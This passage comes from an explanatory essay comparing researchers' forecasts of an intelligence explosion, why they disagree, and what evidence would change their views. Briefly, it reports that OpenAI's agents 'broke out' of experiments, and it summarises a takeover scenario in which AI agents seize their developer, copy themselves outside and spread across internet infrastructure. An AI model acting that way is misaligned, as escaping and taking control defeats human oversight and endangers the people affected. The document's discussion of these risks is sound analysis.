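These examples are good evidence that language models don't yet understand the physical world as people do. They are weaker evidence against an intelligence explosion, because LeCun agrees that AI is very capable in mathematics and software, and AI research consists largely of these. AI could therefore speed up its own development before it can drive a car, and then perhaps discover the methods that LeCun thinks are missing.

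Jordan, a professor emeritus at Berkeley who now works at the French research institute Inria, goes further. In *Michael I. Jordan on AI*, Cerf (2026) asked him about Hinton's warnings. As Jordan describes the argument, Hinton believes that scientists understand how the brain works, can reproduce it in silicon, and can then make many copies that share what they learn, which leads to exponential growth. Jordan finds none of these steps credible.

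Chan and colleagues' argument doesn't depend on copying the brain, so Jordan could be right about the brain without refuting it, and his interview doesn't address their argument. He makes his strongest point about engineering, saying that chemical engineers would never allow explosions just to find out how bad they could get, and that OpenAI's agents broke out because the company's experiments were badly designed.

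### Why they disagree

Several of these people have something to gain, but their interests don't predict their forecasts very well. Erdil works for a leading AI company and expects slower progress than Kokotajlo, who leads a small forecasting group. Christiano sits on OpenAI's board and wants OpenAI to stop some of its most valuable work.

The researchers disagree partly about whether to believe the companies. Salvaggio points out that METR has close ties to the industry and that Anthropic removed the most useful evidence from its report. The report also came out about two weeks before Anthropic planned to go public at a $1.4 trillion valuation, so the company had a motive to appear to be progressing quickly. Mowshowitz has the opposite complaint, asking why anyone needed METR to confirm what Anthropic and OpenAI had been saying for months.

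The share sale is a reason for caution, but Anthropic also has a motive to look safe, and it played down the acceleration in its August risk report. Outsiders can't tell which motive matters more without seeing the data.

The argument about bottlenecks is mostly about chips. Erdil doubts that a fixed number of chips would be enough. Lambert adds that AI companies may not be able to keep devoting the same share of their computing power to research as they go public and their costs face closer scrutiny. Naam's case against an explosion also depends on diminishing returns. Christiano and Kokotajlo accept that these limits exist but expect AI to become a much better researcher before it reaches them.

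People who agree that AI will automate AI research can still disagree about what happens next. Kokotajlo expects current weaknesses, such as needing far more examples than a person does, to disappear fairly quickly once research speeds up. LeCun thinks language models lack something more basic. The researchers on Patel's podcast are in between. Schulman expects spatial tasks and work with physical objects to take longer, and O'Neill mentions limited memory.

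The speed of adoption explains why Narayanan and Christiano can sound as though they are describing different technologies. Narayanan focuses mainly on jobs and the economy, where AI doesn't have much effect until people redesign their work around it. In Christiano's scenario, as Häggström summarises it, a group of AI agents takes control of the company that built them, copies itself outside and spreads through the internet's infrastructure. None of this depends on hospitals or law firms adopting AI. Slow adoption could therefore protect many people's jobs without making a takeover much less likely.

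Narayanan sees a danger in a fully closed loop, in which AI develops its successors without people. He thinks regulating such a loop is more important and more practical than regulating superintelligence. So he and Christiano both care about what happens inside AI companies, though they disagree about how soon it will become dangerous.

### What would change their minds

Lambert and LeCun have said roughly what would count against their views, and Narayanan has named recursive self-improvement as the exception to his. The other entries in the last column are inferences from the reasons people give:

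| Who | Forecast | Main reason | What should change their view |
|---|---|---|---|
| Christiano | One-in-three chance of superintelligence by November 2027 | AI is automating its own development | AI does nearly all the research, but progress doesn't speed up |
| Kokotajlo | Over 50% chance of an explosion within three years | Full automation of AI research is close | The same |
| Patel | Superintelligence by 2030 | AI research has results that a computer can check | AI gets better at research tests but not at other work |
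| Erdil | 10–20% chance of an explosion within three years | Little evidence that software alone can sustain one | Progress keeps accelerating without faster growth in chips |
| Ngo | No superintelligence before about late 2034 | Short timelines tend to be right only about the direction | AI starts to do years-long projects by itself well before then |
| Lambert | No date | Rising costs, crowded research and scarce resources | A fundamental breakthrough |
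| Narayanan | No date | People remain essential, and adoption is slow | AI builds its own successors and progress jumps |
| LeCun | No date | Language is easier than the physical world | Language models control robots that do unfamiliar jobs |
| Jordan | Rejects the idea of superintelligence | No credible route to it | Copies of an AI improve rapidly by sharing what they learn |

A year without superintelligence would do little to settle which forecast was better. Suppose someone considers Christiano's one-in-three estimate and a sceptic's 1% equally plausible. If superintelligence hasn't arrived by November 2027, that person should still give Christiano's estimate about a 40% chance of having been the better one.

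Evidence about the feedback loop could be much more useful. Erdil would move from 20% to 50%, roughly where Kokotajlo is, if he saw evidence four times as likely when the loop is strong as when it isn't. Another year of acceleration without unusual growth in computing power might be such evidence.

Anthropic's automation figures may provide an earlier test. If the share of work that AI completes with little supervision keeps following the same S-shaped curve, it will rise from 26% in August to 90% around January 2027. This is a rough extrapolation from two numbers at one company. If the share does reach 90%, Narayanan expects no sudden change in the pace of progress, while Kokotajlo expects a large acceleration once the remaining work is automated too. To tell who was right, outsiders would also need to know how much computing power Anthropic used for experiments, because a large increase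 in chips could speed up progress even if the feedback loop was weak.
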